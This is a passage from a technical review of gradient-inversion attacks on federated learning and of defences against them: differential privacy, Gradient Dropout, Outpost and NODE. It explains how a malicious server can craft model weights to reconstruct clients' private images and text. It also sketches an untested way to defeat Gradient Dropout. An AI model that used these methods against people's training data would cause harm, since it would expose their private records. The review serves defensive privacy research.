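The attack in *ARES*, which changes only the model's weights, works as follows:

1. The server gives the first convolutional layer random weights and makes the other convolutional layers pass their input straight through.
2. In the first fully connected layer, it gives every neuron the same weights but a different bias. An image activates all the neurons whose thresholds it exceeds, so two neighbouring neurons differ only in the images that fall between their thresholds.
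3. When the client's gradient comes back, the server subtracts each neuron's gradient from its neighbour's. If only one image falls between the two thresholds, dividing the weight part of the difference by the bias part gives that image's activations.
4. The server then looks for the image that would produce these activations and needs the fewest frequency components, much as JPEG compression stores a photograph with few numbers.

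Without noise, the images reconstructed from batches of 32 ImageNet photographs had a PSNR of about 105 decibels. Laplace noise at ε = 10 lowered this to about 20 decibels, increasing the mean squared error roughly 300 million times. The pictures still leaked because the noiseless reconstructions were far more accurate than an attacker would need. At 20 decibels, a pixel's typical error is a tenth of the range from black to white. More noise would have hidden the images better, but it significantly reduced training accuracy.

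The last step probably removes some of the noise, since a photograph can be represented with far fewer frequency components than random noise. The attack's main weakness is that a client who looked at the weights would find a whole layer of identical neurons.

### Images from adapted transformers

Clients often fine-tune a large model by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze the original weights and, for each weight matrix, train two thin matrices whose product they add to it. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna and colleagues, 2026), this reduces an image model's gradient from about 21 million numbers to 3.5 million. The model is a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches, and attacks on the smaller gradient tend to put the patches in the wrong places.

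Badiya and colleagues had the server specify a model that adds a trainable position vector to every patch before each layer. The gradient for a position vector tells the attacker what belongs in that part of the image. The model was also about as accurate as the ordinary one, so clients would have little reason to refuse it. The attack searches the output of an image generator for a picture that fits the gradient. On single CIFAR-10 images, the SSIM was:

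| Defence | Ordinary model | With position vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Clipping to length 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Clipping had almost no effect on the attack, which compares only the angles between gradients. Noise with σ = 0.01 removed most of the advantage of the position vectors. The remaining difference may be due to chance, because the scores varied so much between images.

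### Why values of σ are hard to compare

The attack on text mostly failed at σ = 0.0001, while the 2019 attack by Zhu and colleagues on images failed at 0.1. It would be wrong to conclude that images withstand a thousand times more noise than text, because σ means little without the length of the gradient. That length depends on choices that have nothing to do with privacy:

- Adding up the losses of 32 examples instead of averaging them makes the gradient 32 times longer.
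- A client that takes one step with a learning rate of 0.01 and sends the change in its weights is sending a hundredth of the gradient. Noise with σ = 0.1 then protects it as well as σ = 10 would protect the gradient itself.
- Wang and colleagues found that the code for the 2019 attack and several of its successors draws the initial weights from between −0.5 and 0.5. The default in PyTorch, a common programming framework, is much narrower, at about ±0.036 for a layer with 768 inputs. They argue that wide initial weights make the gradients larger and more informative.
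- Gradients shrink during training, so the same σ hides them better at the end.

The privacy parameter ε does not determine the amount of noise on its own. The scale of Laplace noise is usually the most that one example can change the gradient, divided by ε. At ε = 10, a limit of 1 on that change gives a standard deviation σ of 0.14, and a limit of 10 gives 1.4. Reporting the ratio of the gradient's norm to the noise, ‖g‖/σ, would be much more useful, because it is the signal-to-noise ratio of a matched filter when the attacker's guess is right. Hatamizadeh and colleagues come closer to this than most by setting σ as a multiple of the values in the update.

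### Do the attacks work outside the laboratory?

Many of these results come from conditions that favour the attacker. In a survey published at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Du and colleagues tested attacks by an honest-but-curious server under more ordinary conditions and concluded that the attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible".

Their evidence on images is fairly strong. With ResNet-18 and one training step per round, reconstruction worked only for images smaller than 64×64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. They also proved that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one other input gives the same gradient. This doesn't explain most of the failures, though. For example, a batch of 64 colour images at 128×128 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, far fewer than ResNet-18's roughly 11 million parameters.

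The attacks' reconstructions quickly got worse as clients took more local training steps. On four CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS score (higher means less like the original) rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. Du and colleagues consider anything above 0.1 unrecognisable. Wang and colleagues add that momentum and changing learning rates prevent the server from converting a client's update into an accurate gradient. The attacks also did worse later in training. On one network, the PSNR (lower is worse) stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 of the 100 rounds.

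Even successful attacks often missed important details. When Du and colleagues tried to reconstruct photographs of clocks, they recovered the clocks' outlines but not the times shown.

The objection that these attacks assume the attacker knows the labels seems less serious. The label of a single example leaks so easily that the assumption is harmless, and even for a batch the attacker can often work out which classes are present. Huang and colleagues did find, however, that reconstructions of a batch of 16 images got worse when the attacker also had to work out the labels.

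Whether the attacks are easy to defend against depends on how much accuracy loss is acceptable. Du and colleagues accept a defence if it lowers accuracy by no more than 30%, a loss few hospitals would accept. Their best result came from rounding each gradient entry to two bits rather than adding noise, which lowered accuracy by no more than 5% in one of their tests.

Some of the failures may also come from the attacks rather than from a lack of information in the gradients. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Du and colleagues got a better reconstruction by matching the gradient of one block, with 2.3% of the parameters, than by matching the whole gradient, which made the search harder. Matching only the block lowered the LPIPS score from 0.20 to 0.09.

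The attacks from 2026 weaken the case to different degrees. *ARES* reached about 42 decibels on batches of 256 ImageNet photographs and also worked after several rounds of local training, but it needs a malicious server and was tested only on networks with four layers. The results of the attack on adapted transformers largely agree with the survey. Its SSIM fell from 0.79 for one image to 0.24 for a batch of 16, and stayed at or below 0.24 when clients with 16 images took several steps. This attack also assumes the attacker knows the labels.

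Text is the main exception. Li and Li's attack needs only an honest-but-curious server, and it recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews. When clients trained GPT-2 for 20 passes over their data before sending an update, the recovered text still scored about 96 on ROUGE-1. Local training probably gave little protection because, at a learning rate of only 0.0001, the weights hardly moved and the update stayed close to a sum of ordinary gradients. Fine-tuning often uses rates this low. The tests used sentence-classification datasets, though, and Du and colleagues note that real language models mostly learn to generate text, which produces different gradients.

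Starting from a pre-trained model is not a reliable defence either. Wang and colleagues could hardly recognise images recovered from a network that had already trained on the same data. Badiya and colleagues recovered CIFAR-10 images at 17.7 decibels from a model pre-trained on CIFAR images, and more accurately, at 25.9 decibels, from one pre-trained on ImageNet. An attacker can recover little about data the model already fits, but clients usually join federated learning because their data are new to the model.

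## Setting the noise by differential privacy

Researchers chose most of the noise levels described so far by adding noise until a particular attack failed, which gives no assurance against a different attack. With differential privacy, the developer first sets a limit on what any attacker could learn about one training example, then works out how much noise that limit requires.

### Clipping, noise and the guarantee

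The standard method is DP-SGD. As Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) describe it in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, each step works as follows:

1. Put each training example into the batch with probability q.
2. Compute every example's gradient separately. If it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
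4. Add Gaussian noise of scale σ to every coordinate of the sum, and use the result to update the model.

The ratio σ/C is the noise multiplier. The neuron's gradient, (−4, 2, −6) for the weights and −2 for the bias, has length 7.7. With C = 1, clipping turns it into (−0.52, 0.26, −0.77) and −0.26, and a noise multiplier of 1 means adding noise of scale 1 to each of these numbers. Including or leaving out any one example then moves the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1. Without clipping, one mislabelled or extreme example could have a gradient thousands of times longer than the rest, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it.

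Privacy depends only on the ratio σ/C, but accuracy also depends on C. In *Model Cloaking against Gradient Leakage*, Wei, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier by federated learning and clipped each client's whole update. With a noise multiplier of 3, accuracy was 34% at C = 4 and 65% at C = 1, because the noise was four times as large at the higher limit. Setting C too low also reduces accuracy, because clipping then removes the difference between large and small updates. With a multiplier of 1, lowering C from 1 to 0.5 reduced accuracy from 68.1% to 67.3%.

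Formally, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The outcome is everything the attacker sees, such as all the noisy gradients. One example can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely when ε = 0.1, and nearly 3,000 times more likely when ε = 8. The δ allows for rare exceptions to this limit, and developers usually keep it below one divided by the number of examples.

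### The attacker's test

This definition is equivalent to a limit on membership inference, as Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. Suppose the attacker knows every other example and must decide whether the target was in the data. If the attacker's test raises a false alarm with probability α, it detects a real member with probability at most the smaller of e^ε·α + δ and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ − α).

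The exact limit for Gaussian noise is easy to calculate when every batch contains every example. The attacker subtracts the gradients of the known examples and applies a matched filter to the remainder to get a single reading. In the worst case, the target's gradient has the full length C, so the reading averages C if the target was included and zero if it was not, with a standard deviation of σ in both cases. At a noise multiplier of 1, the two averages are one standard deviation apart. To keep false alarms at 5%, the attacker identifies the target as a member only if the reading is above 1.645 standard deviations. A real member's reading exceeds that threshold with probability Φ(1 − 1.645), or about 26%.

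By the square-root rule, the separation between the two averages after T releases is

μ = √T · C/σ

standard deviations. After four releases, the attacker detects 64% of members. After 100, the separation is 10 and detection is practically certain. Raising the noise multiplier to 10 brings the separation back to 1 and detection back to 26%. This accumulation of privacy loss is called composition.

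A separation of 1 corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Judging from that pair alone, an attacker with 5% false alarms could detect up to 99% of members, but the true limit is 26%. The same noise satisfies many other pairs, with a smaller ε and a larger δ or the reverse, and all of these limits hold at once, so quoting only one pair discards most of what the developer knows about the noise.

Kulynych and colleagues use the whole curve instead. At the same proven level of risk, this allowed about 20% less noise than an earlier method of analysis. In one test, which limited the increase in an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to 15 percentage points, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier built on GPT-2 rose from 52% to 70%. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) warn in *That which we call private* that a better analysis can lower the reported ε by orders of magnitude while the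 actual privacy loss stays the same. But if a developer uses the better analysis to cut the noise, attacks become easier, although the risk remains within the stated limit.

### Random batches

Sampling batches at random gives much more privacy for the same amount of noise. Suppose each example has a 1% chance of joining each batch, so that 100 training steps include it about once on average. With a noise multiplier of 1, an attacker who knew the only step that could have included the target would detect 26% of members. An attacker who has all 100 noisy gradients but doesn't know which steps, if any, included the target would detect only about 7% at the same rate of false alarms.

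Hayes and colleagues give a rough rule for the result:

ε ≈ q√(T·log(1/δ)) / (noise multiplier).

Halving the sampling probability allows half the noise or four times as many steps at the same ε. This rule is unreliable when the noise multiplier is small, so developers compute ε numerically.

The saving depends on the batches being truly random and secret. A server that chooses which clients take part in a round knows who was included, so sampling doesn't protect clients from it. Sampling still protects them from people who see only the finished model.

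### Why filtering cannot beat the guarantee

*Differential Privacy* (2014) points out that any calculation on a differentially private output keeps the same guarantee, a property called post-processing. The limit on the attacker's test covers even the best possible use of the noisy gradients, so an attacker cannot exceed it by averaging them, decomposing them or passing them through a diffusion model. If a denoising attack succeeds, the guarantee was weak or absent, or most of what the attack recovered came from the attacker's prior knowledge.

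For example, *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works even after the client adds a small amount of "differentially private noise". In later work by some of the same researchers, a similar attack reconstructed portraits well at σ = 0.01. Even if the client had clipped its gradient to length 1, this noise would give ε ≈ 5,400 for a single release, which guarantees almost no privacy.

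The developer can also filter the noise without weakening the privacy guarantee, because filtering is post-processing. Optimisers from 2024 and 2025 do this with low-pass filters, which keep the slow changes in the gradient and remove the fast ones. A simple filter is a running average that gives 90% of the weight to the previous average and 10% to the new noisy gradient. This cuts the noise to about 23% of its original scale, but the average lags behind the true gradient as the model changes. A Kalman filter reduces the lag by predicting how the gradient has changed since the last step and taking a weighted average of the prediction and the new noisy gradient. Momentum in ordinary optimisers also averages past gradients, so it already provides some of this benefit.

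### From membership to reconstruction

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, worked out what the guarantee means for reconstruction by an attacker who knows the training algorithm and every training example except one. Let κ be the chance that the attacker's best guess at the missing example would succeed without seeing anything the developer released. If training is differentially private with δ = 0, the chance of success after seeing the release is at most

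κ · e^ε.

Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photographed car whose number plate has four unknown digits, so κ is 1 in 10,000. At ε = 2, the attacker's chance is at most 0.07%. At ε = 8 the limit is 30%, and at ε = 10 it exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

Kulynych and colleagues proved a tighter limit that also covers guessing a single attribute and picking out one person's record. For Gaussian noise with separation μ, the limit is Φ(μ + Φ⁻¹(κ)). The table applies it at δ = 10⁻⁵, where every batch contains every example.

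| Chance without the release | ε ≈ 4.4 (μ = 1) | ε ≈ 10 (μ = 2) | ε ≈ 24 (μ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 39% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 4.3% | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.009% | 0.3% | 23% |

At ε ≈ 10, an attacker may be almost certain of the answer to a yes-or-no question and still have less than a 5% chance of reading the number plate.

An experiment by Wei, Chow and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this limit. They attacked single noisy updates and reported reconstructing 52% of CIFAR-10 images at a noise multiplier of 3. By the formula, that is possible only if guessing the best single image every time would succeed at least 39% of the time, but no single image closely resembles 39% of CIFAR-10. Either their criterion for success was too lenient, or the clients added less noise than the stated multiplier implies.

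Balle and colleagues consider an attacker who knows only that an image, treated as a list of d numbers, has length at most 1. The attacker's chance κ of guessing the whole image to within a distance of 0.5 is then at most 2^(−d). For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, this keeps the limit κ·e^ε below 100% until ε reaches about 543. Real digits are far more predictable than this calculation assumes, so the true protection is weaker. But in their experiments on digits, training with even a large ε stopped an attack on the finished model, with a negligible loss of accuracy. At small ε, the attack produced realistic pictures of the wrong digits.

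Hayes and colleagues gave the attacker every noisy gradient as well. Without prior knowledge of the image, their attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. They also tested an attacker who had a shortlist of ten images that included the right one. This attacker applied a matched filter for each candidate, added up the filter's outputs over all the steps, and chose the candidate with the highest total. The success rate came close to the theoretical limit, so a developer can't assume that real attacks will fall far short of it.

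They also found that ε alone does not determine the risk. With ε = 4 and 100 steps, an attacker choosing from a shortlist of ten images could pick the right one at most about 20% of the time when each batch included 1% of the data, and 35% when it included 99%. The actual attack succeeded about 15% and 32% of the time, respectively. So ε is an imprecise measure of the protection, but the protection is real. Even with the larger batches, an attacker given a list that contained the right image chose wrongly about two times in three. Tan and colleagues go too far when they cite this finding to support their claim that differential privacy cannot defend against reconstruction.

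The estimated privacy risk from the US Census Bureau's 2020 data depends heavily on the analysis. The state-level release has ε = 10.6 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. According to Kulynych and colleagues, a standard analysis allows the release to raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points, while their own analysis limits the increase to at most 52 points. For inferring a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the increase below 0.001 points. That figure seems to apply to guessing whether someone has the disease, and an attacker who always guesses no is already right 99.99% of the time. For picking the right value out of 10,000 equally likely ones, a Gaussian curve with the same worst case allows an increase of about one point.

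### Attackers who know less

All these limits assume an attacker who knows the rest of the training data. *Attaxonomy* (2024) argues that this attacker is often far too strong to guide the choice of ε in practice, and extends the reconstruction guarantee to an attacker who knows only the data's distribution. *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022) finds that a slightly weaker attacker faces much stronger limits under Gaussian noise, especially when the noise is large.

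The million-parameter gradient shows why. At a noise multiplier of 1, an attacker who knows the target's gradient gets a signal of one standard deviation. An attacker who knows nothing about its direction can only check whether the noisy vector is longer than expected. The noise alone has a squared length of about 1,000,000, give or take 1,400, and the target adds 1, which is too little to detect. But real attackers often know something about the direction, and the 2022 paper recommends that developers report its limits alongside the worst-case ones.

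Bourne and Allison keep the strong attacker, but their bound on the attacker's average error can also measure error with LPIPS instead of pixels. On celebrity portraits at ε = 16, using LPIPS raises the guaranteed error from 51% to 59% of the attacker's error without the release.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy limits what an attacker learns from one example's presence in the data, but it does not hide facts about the population. If a hospital's records show that a drug causes a side effect, a good private model should learn this, and anyone can then apply it to a patient who takes the drug, even if that patient's record was never used. Balle and colleagues likewise distinguish reconstruction from property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records from a minority group.

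The guarantee also depends on what counts as one example. If a person contributes ten records and the developer clips each one separately, the person's total contribution can be ten times the limit. A separation of 0.1 for each record, which is almost perfect privacy, then becomes a separation of 1 for the person. Clipping each client's whole update protects everything the client holds, but the noise is tolerable only with many clients. Kulynych and colleagues note that protecting individuals in text from the internet is often infeasible, because information about one person may be spread over many documents.

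Differential privacy protects only the training data, not the model's weights. A developer can publish a differentially private model in full without weakening the guarantee. A company that wants to keep its model secret therefore has to choose the noise on its input gradients some other way.

Finally, the noise has to be added correctly. If each client adds only a share of the noise, a server can remove most of it by filling a round with fake clients. In October 2026, Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system that moves computation from people's devices to the server and lets outsiders verify the privacy guarantee. Google says the new system is faster and more accurate than its earlier one.

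### The cost at current scale

The largest public test of private training from scratch is VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that Google released in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2 at δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps with a noise multiplier of only 0.614. If every sequence had been in every batch, the separation would have been over 500 standard deviations. But the dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 12.7 billion sequences, and an average batch had about 518,000 sequences. Each sequence therefore had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in each batch, and training used it about four times on average.

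The huge batches also kept the noise small relative to the signal. After averaging over the batch, the noise vector was only about 4% as long as the clipping limit. With a batch of 500, it would have been about 39 times as long as the limit. Such large batches require more computing power, and the training ran on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. According to Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement, the noise also makes training less stable.

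The model was also much less capable than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. Its scores were closer to those of GPT-2, which is somewhat larger:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

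Sinha and colleagues estimate the gap at roughly five years of progress, but they detected no memorisation. When they gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training passages, it never continued one with the original text or a close match. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had memorised some passages.

The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. Google's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. By the general rule for groups of examples, the guarantee for a sequence that appears seven times is ε = 14 at δ ≈ 0.00002.

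Private training also makes it harder for models to learn facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They then had it write articles on the same topics and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. The table gives the average share of correct claims.

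| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Differential privacy removed most of the small benefit of fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 the model learned nothing measurable about AI. This is partly intended, since the noise is meant to hide any fact that appears in only one document. But the private models made false claims instead of leaving out the facts they hadn't learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the data. The usual measure of a language model's quality, how well it predicts text, did not reveal the problem.

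Private fine-tuning can lose much less accuracy when the model needs to learn a general skill rather than particular facts. Hayes and colleagues took an image classifier trained on ImageNet and privately retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 93.9% without privacy, 91.3% at ε = 100, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security about everything it learned before.

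Private training has also reached its largest scale in fine-tuning. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. No larger public model seems to have been trained privately from scratch since VaultGemma, which Ramesh and colleagues were still using as their example in September 2026.

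## Shaping the noise to spare accuracy

Plain noise has the same scale on every entry of the gradient. This is wasteful if the client only wants to prevent reconstruction, because some entries reveal more about the private data than others and some matter more to training. The client could instead put most of the noise where it hinders an attacker more than it harms training. Several defences do this, but they differ in where they put the noise.

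### Choosing the noise from an error bound

Chen and colleagues derive the noise levels from the Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound. Let gᵢ be one entry of the clean gradient and σᵢ² the variance of the noise added to it. Let sᵢ be the entry's sensitivity, which is the length of the list of its derivatives with respect to every value in the private input. If the input has m values, any attacker's total squared error is on average at least

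m² / (Σ sᵢ²/σᵢ² + mλ).

The sum is the information in the noisy gradient, and λ measures how precisely the attacker can already predict the most predictable feature of the input. (The proof names the least predictable feature, which would make the bound too high, but the choice of noise doesn't depend on λ.)

To measure the harm to training, they estimate how much the noise makes the loss vary after one small step, which is proportional to Σ gᵢ²σᵢ². For a given amount of harm, the bound is highest when

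σᵢ² ∝ sᵢ / |gᵢ|.

Most of the noise therefore goes to entries that are small but respond strongly to the private input. For the neuron, the gradient's four entries are −4, 2, −6 and −2, and their sensitivities are 7.2, 5.5, 10.3 and 3.7. The ratios of sensitivity to size are 1.8, 2.7, 1.7 and 1.9, so the second weight gets the most noise. But these ratios are so similar that shaping the noise leaks only 2% less information than adding equal noise to every entry, for the same harm. Shaping can help more in a large network with more varied ratios.

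This measure understates the harm because it counts only the noise along the gradient. It would treat unlimited noise on an entry whose gradient is zero as harmless, but noise in other directions also raises the lowest loss that training can reach. Chen and colleagues recognise the problem with zero entries and cap the noise there.

The rule also requires averages over the whole data distribution, which take too long to compute, so the client uses the values for its own batch. The noise levels then depend on the private data and can reveal something about it, which the bound doesn't account for. Doubling all the noise would not reduce this leak, because the ratios between the levels would stay the same. The published algorithm also squares sᵢ, which doesn't match the theorem.

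In tests on handwritten digits, the method made reconstructions about as poor as equal noise did, and the network learned faster. It also offered a better trade-off on CIFAR-10, but there the researchers measured training by the loss after five updates on a batch of eight images, which is weak evidence about a finished model's accuracy. They acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation and that their bound is not tight.

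They tested only the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which they chose because it treats all parameters equally. A better attack would give less weight to the noisier entries. Suppose half of the gradient's squared length lies in entries with σ = 1 and half in entries with σ = 10. Weighting each entry by the inverse of its noise variance makes a matched filter's reading, measured in standard deviations, about five times as large. The attacker doesn't know the exact noise levels, but can estimate them from the current guess.

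### Outpost

Wang and colleagues designed Outpost for clients that take many training steps before sending an update. At each step, the client does the following:

1. Decide at random whether to protect this step. The probability is 1/(1 + βi) at step i, except that the client always protects the first step.
2. Set the smallest 80% of the entries in each layer's gradient to zero.
3. Estimate the Fisher information of every parameter and select the 40% with the highest values in each layer.
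4. Add Gaussian noise to the selected entries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 times the variance of the layer's weights.

Here, Fisher information describes how strongly the model's predictions depend on each parameter, not how precisely an attacker can estimate the input. Wang and colleagues approximate it with squared gradients, so they add the noise to the largest gradient entries, almost the opposite of the rule above. They reason that these entries carry most of the information an attacker needs. They base the noise level on the weights because they had found that gradients leak more when the weights are widely spread.

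Outpost adds noise less often as a client takes more steps, but it doesn't make the noise smaller. With β = 0.1, a client that takes 80 steps protects about 22 of them. In a simulation with 100 clients, Outpost reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2% and slowed training by 1.5%. Laplace noise with a variance of 0.1 reduced accuracy by about 17%.

The main privacy tests used more noise than a client would normally add. Wang and colleagues used the wide initial weights from the 2019 attack's code to help the attacker, and these weights give noise with σ = 0.067. With PyTorch's default weights, a layer with 768 inputs would get σ = 0.00035, almost 200 times less. The accuracy tests apparently used the default weights, so the two sets of results don't describe the same amount of protection. However, Outpost also made reconstructions worse on an ordinary pre-trained ResNet-18.

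Ren and Zhang retested Outpost in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 61.7%, and CI-Net still reconstructed images with an SSIM of 0.94. The accuracy loss is partly due to their setup, in which clients took one step per round. Outpost always protects the first step, so every step was protected.

Neither paper includes an attack designed to defeat Outpost. An honest-but-curious server could easily adapt its attack, because it knows the weights at the start of each round and can calculate every layer's noise level.

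### Gradient Dropout

*Safeguarding Federated Learning from Data Reconstruction Attacks via Gradient Dropout* (Sotthiwat, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces some gradient entries with random values instead of adding noise to all of them. The client keeps each entry with probability p, divides the kept entries by p, and replaces the rest with random draws from a bell curve centred on zero. With p = 0.5, the neuron's weight gradient (−4, 2, −6) might become (−8, 0.3, −12). An entry g still averages p × g/p + (1 − p) × 0 = g, so training moves in the right direction on average.

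On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the defence kept accuracy at about 88%, compared with 89% without it, and SSIM stayed below 0.2 under four attacks. Plain noise had to lower accuracy by at least 12 points to match this protection. On single ImageNet photographs, Gradient Dropout lowered CI-Net's SSIM from 0.986 to 0.024.

Sotthiwat and colleagues guarantee that the protected gradient stays some distance from the real one. In a large network, the cosine between the two is at most about √p. But with p = 0.6, the cosine can still be about 0.77, and distance alone doesn't stop a matched filter.

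They also ran two attacks that they describe as adaptive, using the small network LeNet-5: Mjölnir, the diffusion model that cleans gradients, and Learning to Invert, which trains a network to turn gradients directly into images. Both roughly recovered the objects in the images under plain noise with σ = 0.008. Neither did so under Gradient Dropout, although Learning to Invert still recovered some coarse colours. Mjölnir is designed for noise added to every entry, and the researchers don't specify whether they retrained Learning to Invert on gradients protected by their own method.

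An attack designed for Gradient Dropout would exploit the kept entries, which contain no noise. If the client sends a single gradient and p = 0.6, the right guess matches about 60% of the entries exactly after rescaling, while a wrong guess matches almost none. The division trick also still works. When a neuron's bias entry and one of its weight entries are both kept, which happens 36% of the time, the factor 1/p cancels and dividing the weight entry by the bias entry gives the exact input value. With one example and 100 active neurons in a layer, about 36 neurons give the same correct value for each input number and the rest give scattered wrong ones, so the attacker only has to pick the value that recurs.

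Sotthiwat and colleagues did not test this. They found that the distributions of the first layer's gradients and the random replacements largely overlap, but they don't claim the two are formally indistinguishable. Several training steps per update would make the attack harder, because the update would combine gradients whose replaced entries differ.

### Noise at right angles to the gradient

If only the noise along the gradient affected training, a client could add noise in every other direction without losing accuracy. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) went further and removed the gradient itself. Their client samples random updates at right angles to its gradient and sends one that reduces the loss. But if the loss curves upwards everywhere, no such update can reduce it. For the neuron, every step at right angles to the gradient leaves the output at 4. Ren and Zhang report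 that an error in CENSOR's defence function gave the updates a positive cosine with the true gradient, and that training may fail once it is corrected.

Their own method, Near Orthogonal Gradient Projection (NODE), keeps the gradient and adds noise only at right angles to it. The client chooses a cosine α, such as 0.2, and then does the following:

1. Compute the length of the gradient g.
2. Draw a random number for every entry from a bell curve.
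3. Subtract the part of this random vector that lies along g.
4. Rescale the rest to length ‖g‖√(1 − α²)/α.
5. Add it to g and send the sum.

At α = 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient. With the same random draws as before, (−0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.8), the neuron's gradient becomes (−29.5, 16.1, 9.4) for the weights and 16.9 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (−1.7, 1.0, 0.6), which is nothing like the input (2, −1, 3). Yet a training step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the output for that input from 4 to 4.3, exactly as a clean step does. The noise still affects other examples, and the same step lowers the output for (0, 4, 1) by 0.9, whereas a clean step would leave it unchanged.

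Ren and Zhang tested NODE with three clients, each taking one step per round on a batch of 16 images. They used ResNet-18 with sigmoid activations, which make gradients easier to invert. The SSIM scores here are for CI-Net, the strongest attack on undefended gradients:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 SSIM | Chest X-ray accuracy | Chest X-ray SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.21% | 0.987 | 91.19% | 0.951 |
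| Plain noise, σ = 0.004 | 85.06% | 0.293 | 84.99% | 0.178 |
| Gradient Dropout | 87.84% | 0.165 | 86.24% | 0.078 |
| NODE, α = 0.2 | 90.30% | 0.242 | 89.79% | 0.286 |
| NODE, α = 0.1 | 89.31% | 0.079 | 89.26% | 0.058 |

NODE gave clearly the best trade-off and ran about as fast as plain noise. The value of α matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, CI-Net's SSIM was 0.561 at α = 0.3 and 0.957 at α = 0.7, which is almost the same as with no defence.

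NODE was not the best defence in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, the most successful attack was DGGI, a diffusion-based attack, with an SSIM of 0.156. On ImageNet, plain noise with σ = 0.004 limited DGGI to 0.020, compared with 0.032 for NODE at α = 0.1. Ren and Zhang don't report accuracy on ImageNet, so those results don't show how much accuracy either defence lost.

### An analysis of NODE's claims

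Ren and Zhang attribute NODE's accuracy to keeping the noise at right angles to the gradient, but geometry suggests another explanation. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.0003 with the gradient. Plain noise is therefore already almost at right angles to it. If plain noise were 4.9 times as long as the gradient, the part along the gradient would change the useful part of the step by only about 0.15%, so removing that part can hardly matter to training.

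NODE probably spares accuracy because its noise shrinks with the gradient. Plain noise with σ = 0.004 has a length of about 13 throughout training. NODE at α = 0.2 adds that much noise when the gradient's length is 2.7, and less when the gradient is shorter. The experiments include no comparison between NODE and plain noise scaled to the gradient's length, which would resemble the method of Hatamizadeh and colleagues. Ren and Zhang present their test of different values of α as evidence that the near-right angle helps, but changing α also changes the amount of noise.

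In their convergence theorem, the floor under the loss disappears, again because the noise vanishes with the gradient. However, the largest learning rate the theorem allows is proportional to α², so at α = 0.2 it is 25 times smaller than for clean gradients. The theorem also assumes that the client computes the gradient of the overall loss. A real client uses small batches, whose gradients usually don't vanish when the overall gradient does, so some noise remains and the floor can return. Accuracy fell only slightly in the tests, which suggests that neither problem was serious there.

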